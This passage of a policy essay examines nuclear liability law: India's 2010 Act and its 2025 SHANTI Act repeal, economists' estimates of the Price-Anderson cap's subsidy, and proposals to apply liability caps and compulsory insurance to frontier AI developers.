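India's arrangement was almost the reverse of Japan's. From 2010 to 2025, India capped the operator's liability for a nuclear accident but let the operator recover what it paid from its suppliers. From the 1960s until then, the government had indemnified every supplier, according to *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (2019), a paper from the Indian research institute CSTEP.

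The law changed because India wanted foreign reactors. It had tested a nuclear bomb in 1974 and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so most exporting countries refused to sell it nuclear equipment. In September 2008, as part of a deal with the United States, the exporters made an exception for India. *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?* (Kumar, 2026) counts at least six foreign power projects in the first agreements that followed. But India also needed to join an international treaty on nuclear liability, which required it to have its own liability law.

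### The cap and the two exposed flanks

Parliament passed the *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act* in August 2010, making the operator strictly liable. Only the central government or a company it controlled could be the operator, which in practice meant the Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL).

The operator's liability cap was Rs 1,500 crore (15 billion rupees, or about $160 million at recent exchange rates) per accident for reactors above 10 megawatts of thermal power. The government was liable for the rest, up to a ceiling on all claims combined of 300 million Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The Department of Atomic Energy's *FAQs Version 2.0 on CLND Act 2010* puts this ceiling at about Rs 3,167 crore. The government could take "additional measures" beyond that ceiling but did not have to.

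Section 17 of the Act let the operator, after paying victims, recover the money in three situations. Two of these, a written contract that allowed it and an act meant to cause damage, are normal in nuclear law. The third was new and covered any accident that resulted from an act of the supplier or its employees, including the supply of equipment with "patent or latent defects" or substandard services.

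Section 46 also worried suppliers. It stated that the Act was "in addition to, and not in derogation of, any other law", and that nothing in it exempted the operator from other proceedings. Although the second half names only the operator, lawyers writing for the Indian legal publisher Manupatra read the first half more broadly, and thought suppliers could still be liable under ordinary tort law.

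Suppose a faulty valve causes an accident that does Rs 5,000 crore of damage. The operator pays Rs 1,500 crore and the government about Rs 1,667 crore, leaving about Rs 1,833 crore uncompensated. The operator can then recover its Rs 1,500 crore from the valve maker. If the lawyers were right, victims could also sue the valve maker for the uncompensated amount, bringing its total bill to about Rs 3,333 crore. A worse accident would raise that bill, with no fixed limit. The Act's ceiling on claims would not protect the valve maker, because these victims would be suing under a different law.

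### Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, which settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million. Many Indians thought this far too little. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering the nuclear bill, a court in Bhopal convicted several of the subsidiary's Indian managers and sentenced them to two years in prison. The timing made it harder to persuade legislators to excuse foreign companies from paying for an industrial disaster.

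The bill became harsher on suppliers as it went through Parliament. An earlier draft, reproduced in the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *PLBS Addendum on Civil Nuclear Liability Bill* (2020), let the operator recover from a supplier only for a "wilful act or gross negligence". The final text dropped that condition, so the operator could recover for an ordinary manufacturing defect. The Bharatiya Janata Party pressed for tougher terms while in opposition, then repealed them fifteen years later when it was in government.

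### Agreed in principle

The French company Areva was to build six reactors at Jaitapur in Maharashtra. With a capacity of more than 9,000 megawatts, the plant would be the largest nuclear plant in the world. India also set aside sites for the two American vendors, at Mithi Virdi in Gujarat for Westinghouse and at Kovvada in Andhra Pradesh for General Electric, which by then sold reactors jointly with Hitachi. None of the three projects has reached construction.

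General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, said in September 2015 that he would not invest in Indian nuclear power under the existing liability law, because no project was worth putting the company at risk. Westinghouse also complained about the law but kept negotiating. In June 2016 the Indian and US governments announced that engineering and site design for six Westinghouse reactors would begin immediately, with contracts to follow by June 2017. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, after heavy losses on its reactors in Georgia and South Carolina.

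### Reassurance

By the time Immelt spoke, the Indian government had already tried to address the objection without asking Parliament to change the law. In February 2015, weeks after President Obama visited Delhi, it published answers to frequently asked questions about the Act, and it organised an insurance pool. The later version of those answers contains the fullest official argument that suppliers had little to fear.

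The Department of Atomic Energy argued that the operator could never recover more than it had paid, so no supplier could owe more than Rs 1,500 crore. It noted that the upper house had voted down an amendment to remove this limit, and that both houses had rejected amendments extending section 46 to suppliers. The operator could recover from a supplier only during the reactor's first licence period or the product guarantee period, whichever was longer, typically five to seven years. A pool formed by the government reinsurer, GIC Re, and 11 Indian insurers could cover the full Rs 1,500 crore. The pool has sold policies to operators since 2015 and to suppliers since 2018.

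If this reading was correct, the suppliers' exposure was small, since $160 million is less than 1 percent of the more than $20 billion that the plant at Jaitapur would cost. It would also be hard to explain why General Electric, a much larger company than any Indian valve maker, refused an insurable risk of that size.

But the department's reading was only an opinion, and after an accident a court facing thousands of victims would have decided the question. PRS Legislative Research's *The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Rules, 2011* had noted early on that it was unclear whether a contract limiting what the operator could recover would also limit its claims for defects. The government answered that the two provisions should be read together. That may well have been right, but a vendor's lawyers could not rely on it. Suppliers probably feared the Rs 1,500 crore less than the chance that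 their actual liability would be higher.

### Who built anyway

Russia is supplying six reactors of 1,000 megawatts each for the Kudankulam plant in Tamil Nadu. An article from the Russian outlet Life.ru (2026), *Россия и Индия согласовали планы строительства новых атомных станций* ("Russia and India have agreed plans to build new nuclear plants"), reports that two are running, two are close to completion and two are at an earlier stage of construction. The first pair dates from before the Act. Russian officials argued for years that a 2008 agreement also exempted the second pair, but India and Russia signed contracts for that pair in 2014 and for the third in 2017, while section 17 was in force.

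A vendor was therefore willing to sell reactors under the law that General Electric called unacceptable. But Rosatom, the Russian vendor, is state-owned, so its losses would fall on the Russian government, which also had diplomatic reasons to want the work. The Ontario Hydro case has the same difficulty, except that there the government-owned company was the operator rather than the vendor.

India also kept building reactors of its own design. Three 700-megawatt units began supplying power between 2021 and 2025, and World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (October 2026) reported that technical studies had begun on the site of two more, at Kakrapar in Gujarat. Most of the private Indian firms involved did not have to accept the exposure to liability that American firms refused. In its contracts for these heavy-water reactors, NPCIL declared itself the "supplier"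 because it owned the design. It took the same role for spare parts sold to plants built before the Act. As both operator and supplier, NPCIL could recover only from itself, so component makers were protected much as they had been before 2010.

So the Indian reactors do not show that the exposure was harmless. NPCIL probably would not have adopted this arrangement if its suppliers had been content. Even with it, the programme ran late. Business Standard's *Rajasthan nuclear power project delays expose gaps in vendor ecosystem* attributes the delays at one site to vendors' shortcomings, not liability.

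### Price and land

The Western projects had other problems, any of which might have stopped them. Areva and NPCIL argued for years about what Jaitapur's electricity would cost, while reactors of the same design ran many years late in Finland and France. Areva's finances collapsed, and the French utility EDF took over its reactor business. EDF made a binding offer for Jaitapur in 2021, and India had not accepted it five years later.

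If state ownership explains why Rosatom accepted section 17, then Areva and EDF, which the French state controlled, should have been nearly as willing to accept it. They did not sign, which suggests that price mattered at least as much as liability at Jaitapur.

Local people also objected to losing land and to living beside a reactor. Kumar notes that protests soon followed the announcements. Westinghouse's project was moved from Mithi Virdi partly because farmers there opposed it, and went to Kovvada instead. But protest alone did not decide which projects survived, since the government pushed the Kudankulam plant through despite large protests there after Fukushima.

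India had hoped for 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, but had only 8.78 at the end of 2025. It isn't possible to say how much of the shortfall section 17 caused. General Electric is the clearest case of a company that stayed out because of the law. Among companies that might have come in despite it, the clearest case is Westinghouse.

### The repeal

The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act, took effect on 21 December 2025. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's summary, calls suppliers' old exposure "open ended" and a key factor in keeping foreign vendors away. The new law removes the operator's right to recover from suppliers for defects. A supplier now owes the operator money only if it agreed to in a contract or if somebody caused the accident deliberately. The government's explanation, the Press Information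 Bureau's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Bill* (2025), does not mention this change, though it spends several paragraphs on the need for more capacity.

Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, objects that the threat of having to pay made suppliers more careful. The objection is reasonable in principle, but by the government's account the threat lasted five to seven years and an insurer would pay, so it cannot have worried suppliers much.

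The SHANTI Act kept the operator's cap but replaced the single figure with a scale.

| Reactor's heat output | Operator's cap under the 2010 Act | Operator's cap under the SHANTI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | Rs 1,500 crore | Rs 3,000 crore |
| Above 1,500 and up to 3,600 MW | Rs 1,500 crore | Rs 1,500 crore |
| Above 750 and up to 1,500 MW | Rs 1,500 crore | Rs 750 crore |
| Above 150 and up to 750 MW | Rs 1,500 crore | Rs 300 crore |
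| From 10 to 150 MW | Rs 1,500 crore | Rs 100 crore |

The operator's liability cap rose only for the largest reactors, such as the French ones planned for Jaitapur. For small reactors it fell by as much as 93 percent. The ceiling on all claims stayed at 300 million Special Drawing Rights, according to Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*. Lowering the operator's cap therefore shifts losses to taxpayers first, and victims lose no compensation unless total claims exceed that ceiling. Private Indian companies may now own and run reactors, so the cap benefits shareholders for the first time.

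### Announcements and orders since

No foreign vendor appears to have signed a reactor contract under the new law by early December 2026, despite many announcements.

In May about 20 American nuclear executives toured India. *US nuclear industry to closely follow SHANTI Act implementation in India* reports that their leader, Maria Korsnick of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, told Singh that companies would still look carefully at "contract terms, recourse, insurance, and dispute resolution" before making major commitments. In June the Indian and French leaders discussed the new law in Nice, but *Why India-France Nuclear Ties Are Set For A Strategic Upgrade* (Bhuyan, 2026) still describes Jaitapur as a proposed project. In September officials from the two countries again discussed deploying French reactors, according to IANS's *India, France double down on power sector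 cooperation* (2026).

South Korean firms signed 14 memorandums of understanding in Mumbai in November. Indian Defense News' *India's Nuclear Expansion Opens Supply Chain Opportunities For Korean Equipment Firms* (2026) singles out one as notable, a $5 million agreement for inspection services. Rosatom, the vendor that needed the repeal least, came closest to an order. Its head, Alexei Likhachev, said papers for a new Russian site were ready, but RIA Novosti's *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* ("Russia and India have agreed to build large and small nuclear plants") (2026) quotes him as hoping that India would approve them at the next round of talks.

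A year is too short to judge the SHANTI Act. The government published draft rules to replace the 2011 liability rules only on 14 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *India’s Electricity Sector Quarterly Round-Up July-September 2026* (2026). The 2011 rules set a minimum for what the operator could recover under a contract, so the change matters to any vendor whose remaining liability depends on its contract. The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) reported that American companies were preparing comments on the draft. If the final rules make clear how much an operator can recover from a vendor, and General Electric and Westinghouse still do not sell reactors to India, price will look like the better explanation for their lack of sales before 2025 as well.

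### Vendors and the ceiling

From 2010 to 2025, India kept nuclear suppliers exposed to liability for accidents, and General Electric stayed out of the market. This is better evidence that vendors would refuse to build without protection than their testimony in 1957, when Congress did not test the threat. But General Electric had plenty of other customers, so it may have been easier for the company to stay out of India.

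The Price-Anderson Act both limited victims' claims and protected suppliers from having to pay them. India's law limited claims throughout this period, at a sum far below the damage a bad accident could do, but the two American vendors were not satisfied because they could still end up paying. The same companies sold reactors in Japan, which had no limit on claims but protected suppliers completely. Vendors seem to have cared about a limit on claims only when it ensured that no one could make them pay. American suppliers said much the same in 1975.

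The American ceiling did protect vendors from liability, but a rule like Japan's would have done the same while leaving victims free to pursue Commonwealth Edison for the rest of their losses. So the vendors' threats, even if sincere, justify protecting vendors but not imposing the ceiling.

India's experience doesn't show whether a private company such as Commonwealth Edison would have built on those terms, because NPCIL belonged to the government, which owed the damages above the cap anyway. Private companies may now apply for licences, but their decisions won't show this either, because they will have a cap from the start.

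## What the cap was worth

Executives told Congress what they feared from an accident, but not how much money the liability cap would save them. Economists later tried to estimate the savings, usually as an implicit subsidy per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Nobody sells insurance above the cap, so economists have to infer its price.

### Pricing cover that nobody sells

An insurer that only wants to break even charges the average loss it expects to pay. One way to find the average loss above a cap is to take the damage one dollar at a time. Victims lose the first dollar above the cap in every accident that passes it, but they lose the dollar that takes the total past $50 billion only in accidents at least that large. The average yearly loss on any one dollar is the chance that damage reaches it in that year. Adding up those chances, from the cap to the worst possible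 loss, gives the subsidy:

*S* = ∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, from *x* = *C* to *x* = *W*

Here *S* is the subsidy per reactor-year, *C* is the cap, *W* is the worst possible loss, and P(*L* > *x*) is the chance that an accident in a given year does more than *x* dollars of damage.

In an invented example, the yearly chance of damage above *x* billion dollars is 0.0001/*x*, so a loss above $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance and a loss above $10 billion has a one in 100,000 chance. The integral is then 0.0001 × ln(*W*/*C*) billion dollars.

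| Cap | Worst loss $10 billion | Worst loss $100 billion | Worst loss $100 billion, every accident ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.56 billion (1957) | $288,000 | $518,000 | $5.2 million |
| $7 billion (1988) | $36,000 | $266,000 | $2.7 million |
| $16.3 billion (now) | $0 | $181,000 | $1.8 million |

The subsidy rises tenfold if accidents are ten times as likely, but under the 1957 cap it less than doubles if the worst possible loss is ten times as large. This is because the curve assumes that larger accidents are proportionately rarer. If very large accidents were less rare than that, the size of the worst loss would affect the subsidy much more. There have been too few accidents to know which kind of curve is right.

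A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time makes about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a subsidy of $79 million a year is worth one cent per kilowatt-hour. The $518,000 in the table is worth less than a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

### Working back from the insurance premium

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, replaced the invented curve with a log-logistic curve fitted to data. On this curve, the chance of damage above *q* is 1/(1 + e^*a* *q*^*b*), where *a* determines how common accidents are and *b* determines how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. The curve's shape comes from models in which a serious accident requires several independent failures in a row.

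Dubin and Rothwell used two facts to estimate the two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*, in their distribution of accident losses. The first was the premium for the first $160 million of cover, which should reflect how often the insurer expects to pay. The second was the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. They then calculated the expected loss above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, or about 0.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

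Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, pointed out that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contract. The insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that they paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. On that assumption, an accident that does $5 billion of damage costs the insurers nothing, so the premium puts no limit on how often such accidents happen. Since each one actually costs the insurers $160 million, a modest premium implies that they are rare. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated subsidy by a factor of four to ten, to $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it, or about 0.17 and 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

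Even the corrected figures look too high given the assumptions behind them. In their later paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes use two American inputs: $280,000 a year for the part of the premium that covers accident costs, and an 8 in 10 million chance each year of damage of $10 billion or more. Fitting the log-logistic curve to these inputs gives a subsidy of only about $70,000 per reactor-year under the 1957 cap, even with no upper limit on the damage. Either the printed equations leave out a step or the estimate is roughly 200 times too high.

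Their Canadian estimates have a similar problem. In 1995, insurance for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, cost C$125,000 a year for C$75 million of cover, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes treated C$87,500 of this as the expected cost of accidents. That sum pays for one full claim about every 860 years, so accidents above C$75 million can't be more frequent than that. If every one of them did C$10 billion of damage, the average loss above the cap would be about C$11.6 million a year. For a worst case of C$10 billion, Heyes and Liston-Heyes got C$10.3 million or C$11.4 million, depending on the probability they assumed for it. The lower figure assumes such an accident happens once in a million years.

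The estimates are therefore close to the highest the premium could allow, as if nearly every insured accident were a catastrophe. This is why they depend much more on the size of the worst accident than on its probability. Making the C$10 billion accident ten times more likely raised the subsidy by only 11 percent, while making it ten times larger raised the subsidy about elevenfold. Across ten scenarios, the subsidy ranged from 0.01 to 3.58 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, and in most it was below 1 cent.

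Heyes and Liston-Heyes compared this with the harm that other power stations cause without paying for it. A study of Ontario Hydro's alternatives had put that harm at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for existing coal plants with scrubbers and 1.4 cents for efficient gas plants. On those figures, the Canadian cap gave nuclear power no unfair advantage over coal.

Anthony Heyes later rejected the precision of both American estimates, including his own. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002), he wrote that he knew "squat about nuclear power" and that the method assumed somebody inside the insurance company knew the true odds and had set the premium accordingly. He thought nobody did, because insurers and economists were equally ignorant. He did not think his figure was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's, and guessed that the subsidy might be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents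 per kilowatt-hour. At 30 cents, it would be about $2.4 billion a year for a single large reactor.

At the Canadian trial in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter, a witness for the plaintiffs, had no figure for Canada, so he cited Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of $22 million. He said it amounted to roughly half the capital cost of a reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes later reduced the estimate to $2.3 million.

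### Working forward from accident studies

Economists can estimate the cap's value without using the premium by multiplying an engineer's estimate of how often a catastrophe happens by an estimate of its cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) did this for new American plants under a cap of about $10 billion. It took the probabilities of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a Department of Energy study of a release near Philadelphia, valuing each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It concluded that an accident costing about $500 billion would happen 3 times in 100 million years, and that the subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor-year.

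Those numbers are inconsistent, because $500 billion times 3 in 100 million is $15,000 a year. The $600,000 corresponds to a chance of a little over one in a million, which is close to the upper limit that the office took from the Surry study. The error doesn't change the office's conclusion. It estimated that a premium of $6 million a year would add 1 percent to the levelized cost of nuclear power, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life. It also put the levelized cost of a new reactor about 30 percent above that of a conventional coal or gas plant. On these figures, a subsidy of $600,000 would almost never decide which type of plant a utility built.

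Doug Koplow, a consultant on energy subsidies, gave much higher figures for the cap in *Still Not Viable without Subsidies* (Koplow 2011), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power. He adopted a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which he put at between $800 million and several billion dollars a year for the whole industry. He estimated all continuing subsidies to privately owned reactors at 0.74 to 4.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most of that spread came from uncertainty about the cap.

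Koplow attributed his upper figure to Heyes, whom he credited with a range of 0.5 to 2.5 cents, but Heyes gave a range of 0.5 to 30. Heyes also wrote that his work with Liston-Heyes implied a subsidy of "perhaps 2¢ to 3¢ per kilowatt-hour". That looks like a misplaced decimal point, since $2.3 million a reactor-year is about 0.03 cents. Koplow's 2.5 cents may be the midpoint of the 2-to-3-cent range, though he doesn't say so.

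Koplow also cited a French estimate by Fiore (2008) of at most 3.3 million euros a reactor-year, well below 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fiore started from the chance of a core meltdown and reduced it by the chance that the containment would hold. Koplow objected that it was unclear whether she had counted attacks on a plant or accidents involving stored fuel. He also faulted the Congressional Budget Office for showing too little of its method, a fair criticism given the arithmetic.

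| Estimate | Cap | Dollars per reactor-year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | 0.76 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million | 0.28 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | 0.17 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.008 |
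| Koplow | About $12 billion | $8 million to $197 million | 0.1 to 2.5 |

The table converts each figure for a 1,000-megawatt plant and ignores inflation, which would raise the older estimates.

The largest figures are hard to reconcile with the accident record if they represent average losses. At 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, American reactors would cause about $20 billion of uncompensated damage in an average year, equivalent to an accident on the scale of Fukushima every four years. Dubin and Rothwell's $60 million per reactor per year is also hard to reconcile with the record. The United States had 80 licensed reactors in late 1982, so losses above the cap would have averaged $4.8 billion a year, or one $10 billion accident every two years, and no American accident has come near that size.

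Koplow also made an estimate from an actual accident. In posts collected on his website, in Earth Track's *Price-Anderson* (2019), he divides the cost of Fukushima by all the nuclear electricity Japan generated from 1980 to 2009. The government's first contribution of $26 billion comes to 0.39 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an estimated total cost of $246 billion comes to 3.7 cents. This method doesn't require guessing the probability of an accident. But he used Japan because the accident happened there, and the same method applied to the United States would give a subsidy of almost nothing. The larger total also includes cleaning up the plant itself, which no liability cap covers.

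The published estimates all predate the present American cap. A simple way to update them is to calculate how often a catastrophe would have to happen for the subsidy to be large. A loss as large as Fukushima's $90 billion at one American reactor would now exceed the cap by about $74 billion. For the subsidy to be worth one cent per kilowatt-hour, such an accident would have to happen every 940 reactor-years, or once a decade among the 94 licensed reactors. For a tenth of a cent, it would have to happen about once a century. Once a century is pessimistic but not absurd, so the present subsidy could be larger than the Congressional Budget Office thought and still be far below Koplow's upper figure.

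### Full insurance or bankruptcy

Operators saved something every year by not carrying the risk of an accident that cost more than the limit, even though none occurred. Some defenders of the Act deny that this was a subsidy. Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that the government had not subsidised anyone, because no accident had ever cost more than the limit. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed, which is right as far as it goes.

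Geoffrey Rothwell, who had helped produce the $60 million estimate, made a better objection. Rothwell (2002), *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, a Stanford University policy brief, concluded that "there has been no direct subsidy" through the Act. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, summarises his reasoning. A company in any other hazardous business buys as much insurance as it can and carries the rest of the risk itself, up to the point of bankruptcy. Many nuclear companies were worth less than the Price-Anderson limit, so accident victims would have collected less under ordinary law.

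The premium-based estimates compare the cap with full insurance, which no law requires of chemical plants or dams. Rothwell compares it with the liability of a firm that can go bankrupt, which makes the cap worth much less to the operator. On the invented curve, with the 1957 cap and a worst loss of $100 billion, if victims could have reached $2 billion of a utility's assets once the first $560 million ran out, the utility would have paid for damage between $0.56 billion and $2.56 billion. Avoiding that liability would have been worth about $152,000 a year to the utility. The other $366,000 of the $518,000 would have fallen on victims with or without the cap.

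The cap's value to a company deciding whether to build depended on what the company would have had to pay without the Act, and bankruptcy would have limited that amount. Bankruptcy is therefore a better comparison than full insurance for judging whether the cap was necessary, though full insurance is the right comparison for measuring how much accident risk the public carried. Compared with bankruptcy, the cap was worth less to the utilities than most published figures suggest. Koplow reports that by 2004 nearly 30 percent of American reactors belonged to stand-alone limited liability companies, which may own little except the plant. The cap is worth even less to such an owner, although insurers ask its parent company to guarantee the retrospective premiums. It was worth more to a vendor as rich as General Electric.

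### Why companies fought for a small subsidy

If the low estimates are right, the industry's support for the Act needs explaining. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Koplow quotes the rating agency Fitch, which called the 2005 extension "vital" to further investment, and asks why the industry fought for more than half a century to keep the subsidy if it was worth so little. On his website he argues that if the subsidy is tiny, Congress should end the cap and let operators buy the extra cover at almost no cost. The American Institute for Economic Research, which favors nuclear power more than Koplow does, also wants Congress to repeal the Act, so that private insurers can take over the regulation of safety (*Nuclear Power: A Free Market Approach*, 2026).

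The industry lobbied for the cap partly because lobbying is cheap. A subsidy of $2.3 million per reactor per year was worth over $230 million a year to the industry when it had about 100 reactors. Companies would lobby hard for that much even if they would have kept building and running reactors without it.

The more serious answer is the fear of ruin. On the invented curve, where the 1957 cap is worth only $518,000 a year, damage from an accident exceeds the cap about once in 5,600 reactor-years. That is a one-in-140 chance over a reactor's forty-year life, or about one in 14 for a company with ten reactors. Few executives would ignore that chance of a claim that might destroy the company, however small the average cost. Shareholders who own stock in many companies have less reason to worry, because they would lose only one of their investments. *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011),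 a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, similarly argues that investors avoid projects with uncertain liabilities and that a single event can wipe out a nuclear company.

A company that fears ruin would normally buy insurance, but insuring against a catastrophe can cost far more than the average loss, because investors expect a return on the money they put at risk. If they wanted 2 percent a year to cover the damage between the first $560 million and the $7 billion of property damage in the 1957 Brookhaven study, they would charge about $129 million a year. The same capital could cover every reactor in the country, since two catastrophes in one year are very unlikely. Shared among five plants, the charge would have been about $26 million a year each, which would probably have stopped most of them. The government's indemnity fee for a large plant was $18,000. Shared among 94 reactors,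 the same cover costs about $1.4 million a year each.

The 2 percent figure is invented, but it matters less than the number of reactors sharing the cost. Full cover would have been ruinously expensive when there were only a few reactors, and affordable once there were many. This supports the claim that the industry needed protection for a while when it was young, and counts against the claim that it will need the same protection in 2065.

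The cover was also probably not for sale at any price in 1957, since the insurers had offered all they could. The difficulty lasted long after that. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, quotes testimony from the American insurance pool that nuclear risks present "normally overwhelming obstacles", among them the size of a possible catastrophe and the lack of any reliable way to predict one. The group takes this as proof that the industry isn't viable, but it also supports the companies' complaint that they could not simply buy the cover they needed.

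Koplow doubts that insurers ever reached the limit of what they could cover. He notes that Constellation Energy, which planned a new reactor in Maryland, carried more than $6 billion of cover for its own property and lost business, 14 times what one reactor had to provide for damage to everyone else. But about half of the $6 billion was a separate limit for certain terrorist attacks, and without it the ratio is about seven. A plant's maximum value also tells an insurer the most it can lose, whereas nobody can set such a figure for the surrounding region. The comparison still suggests that insurers would have sold more liability cover if operators had paid for it, though not tens of billions of dollars.

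Without the cap, fear of ruin might also have raised the cost of financing, which could matter more than the subsidy. In the Congressional Budget Office's study, a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost about $2.4 billion to build before interest. If lenders and shareholders had wanted one percentage point more because of unlimited liability, the plant would have cost about $24 million a year more to finance, or 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is ten times the lower estimate by Heyes and Liston-Heyes. Koplow suspects that much of the cap's value came from cheaper financing. He may be right, but there is little direct evidence, and the utilities were vague about it in 1975.

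The 1988 change fits the idea that companies cared more about avoiding ruin than about the subsidy. Raising the cap to $7 billion cut Heyes and Liston-Heyes' estimate of the subsidy by more than 80 percent, yet the industry kept fighting for renewal. The higher cap reduced the public's share of the risk but left each company almost as well protected from ruin, because most of the extra money would come from the other operators. The company that caused an accident would still face a modest, predictable bill. Koplow calculated that a reactor's own share in 2010 was worth about $450 million, out of total cover worth about $8.5 billion, after allowing for payments spread over several years.

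Fear of ruin can therefore explain why a cap with a small average value mattered so much to the companies, but the unlimited indemnity they asked for in 1956 would also have removed that fear. On the invented curve, an unlimited indemnity for 94 reactors, starting above the 1957 cap, would cost taxpayers about $49 million a year on average. Congress could have promised full compensation for very little if the low estimates are right. If the high ones are right, the promise would have been expensive, and Congress left an equally large cost with the people who lived near the plants when it chose a cap instead.

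## Proposals to cap liability for frontier AI

In 1957 Congress had to choose between a liability cap, an unlimited indemnity and ordinary liability law for nuclear power. Legislators now face much the same choice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nuclear insurance has become a popular precedent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, said in November 2025 that AI companies should have to buy similar insurance.

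Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, made the fullest proposal to borrow the nuclear liability cap as well. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he calls nuclear power a "successful precedent" and proposes that developers carry strict, exclusive and limited liability for AI catastrophes, and that the law require them to insure against it.

### Strict, exclusive and limited

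The rules would apply only to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the definition open but suggests that a law could base it on the amount of damage, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the kind of target (such as critical infrastructure).

After such an event, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer would lose most of its defences, though it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, and that this becomes more often true as models act more independently. This part of the proposal resembles the waiver of defences that Congress added to the Price-Anderson Act in 1966, and it doesn't depend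 on any claim about why companies built reactors.

Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, not from the chipmaker, the cloud company or the business that deployed the model. Trout expects this to reduce litigation and make insurance easier to get. If ten companies could each be liable for the same accident, an insurer that covered several of them might have to pay several times over, so it would offer each of them less coverage. He says exclusive liability mirrors the nuclear precedent, but it is closer to Japanese and Canadian law than to American law, under which victims may still sue a reactor vendor.

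Trout gives four reasons for the cap, starting with bankruptcy. A company can't pay more than it has, so a legal cap costs victims nothing if it is well above what the developer could pay. If the law also requires insurance, victims collect more than they would have without it. Rothwell made a similar argument about small nuclear utilities. But a cap that high doesn't help the developer either, because its owners would lose everything before damages reached the cap. It therefore can't relieve the fear of ruin that made the 1957 cap valuable to reactor companies.

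Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, because the risks are so large and uncertain. This is the closest he comes to saying that a cap is necessary. However, an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, whatever the developer owes, so a cap on liability reduces the premium only if it reduces what the insurer might have to pay. Reactor insurers offered at most $60 million of cover in 1957 and would have done so without the Act's ceiling. Congress could require AI developers to carry $2 billion of cover and still let victims claim more than that.

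Trout's next reason is that he expects a developer's spending on preventing rare catastrophes to stop rising once the possible damages are large enough. Raising a cap much above $200 billion, for example, would then reduce how much AI companies do without making them any more careful. He offers no evidence for that figure. The Canadian judge in the Energy Probe case did find that liability rules had not changed how utilities ran their reactors, but those utilities, unlike American AI developers, had to satisfy a licensing authority.

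Finally, Trout argues that AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it, which justifies keeping premiums affordable. That argument supports a subsidy, but a cap is only one way to provide one, and it takes the money from people harmed in an accident.

To see who would gain from such a cap, suppose an AI system does $300 billion of damage, the law requires $2 billion of insurance, and the cap is $200 billion. One developer has $10 billion of assets that victims could reach, and another has $400 billion.

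| What victims collect | Developer with $10 billion | Developer with $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No special law and no insurance | $10 billion | $300 billion |
| Compulsory insurance, no cap | $12 billion | $300 billion |
| Compulsory insurance and a $200 billion cap | $12 billion | $200 billion |

The insurance helps the smaller company's victims, and the cap doesn't affect them. The cap leaves the larger company's victims $100 billion worse off, so a cap of this size protects only the developers that could best afford to pay.

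### Insurers as private regulators

The case for compulsory insurance is stronger. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risk. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into an annual bill that even an overconfident executive has to pay. Requiring every developer to buy cover also keeps insurers from ending up with only the riskiest customers.

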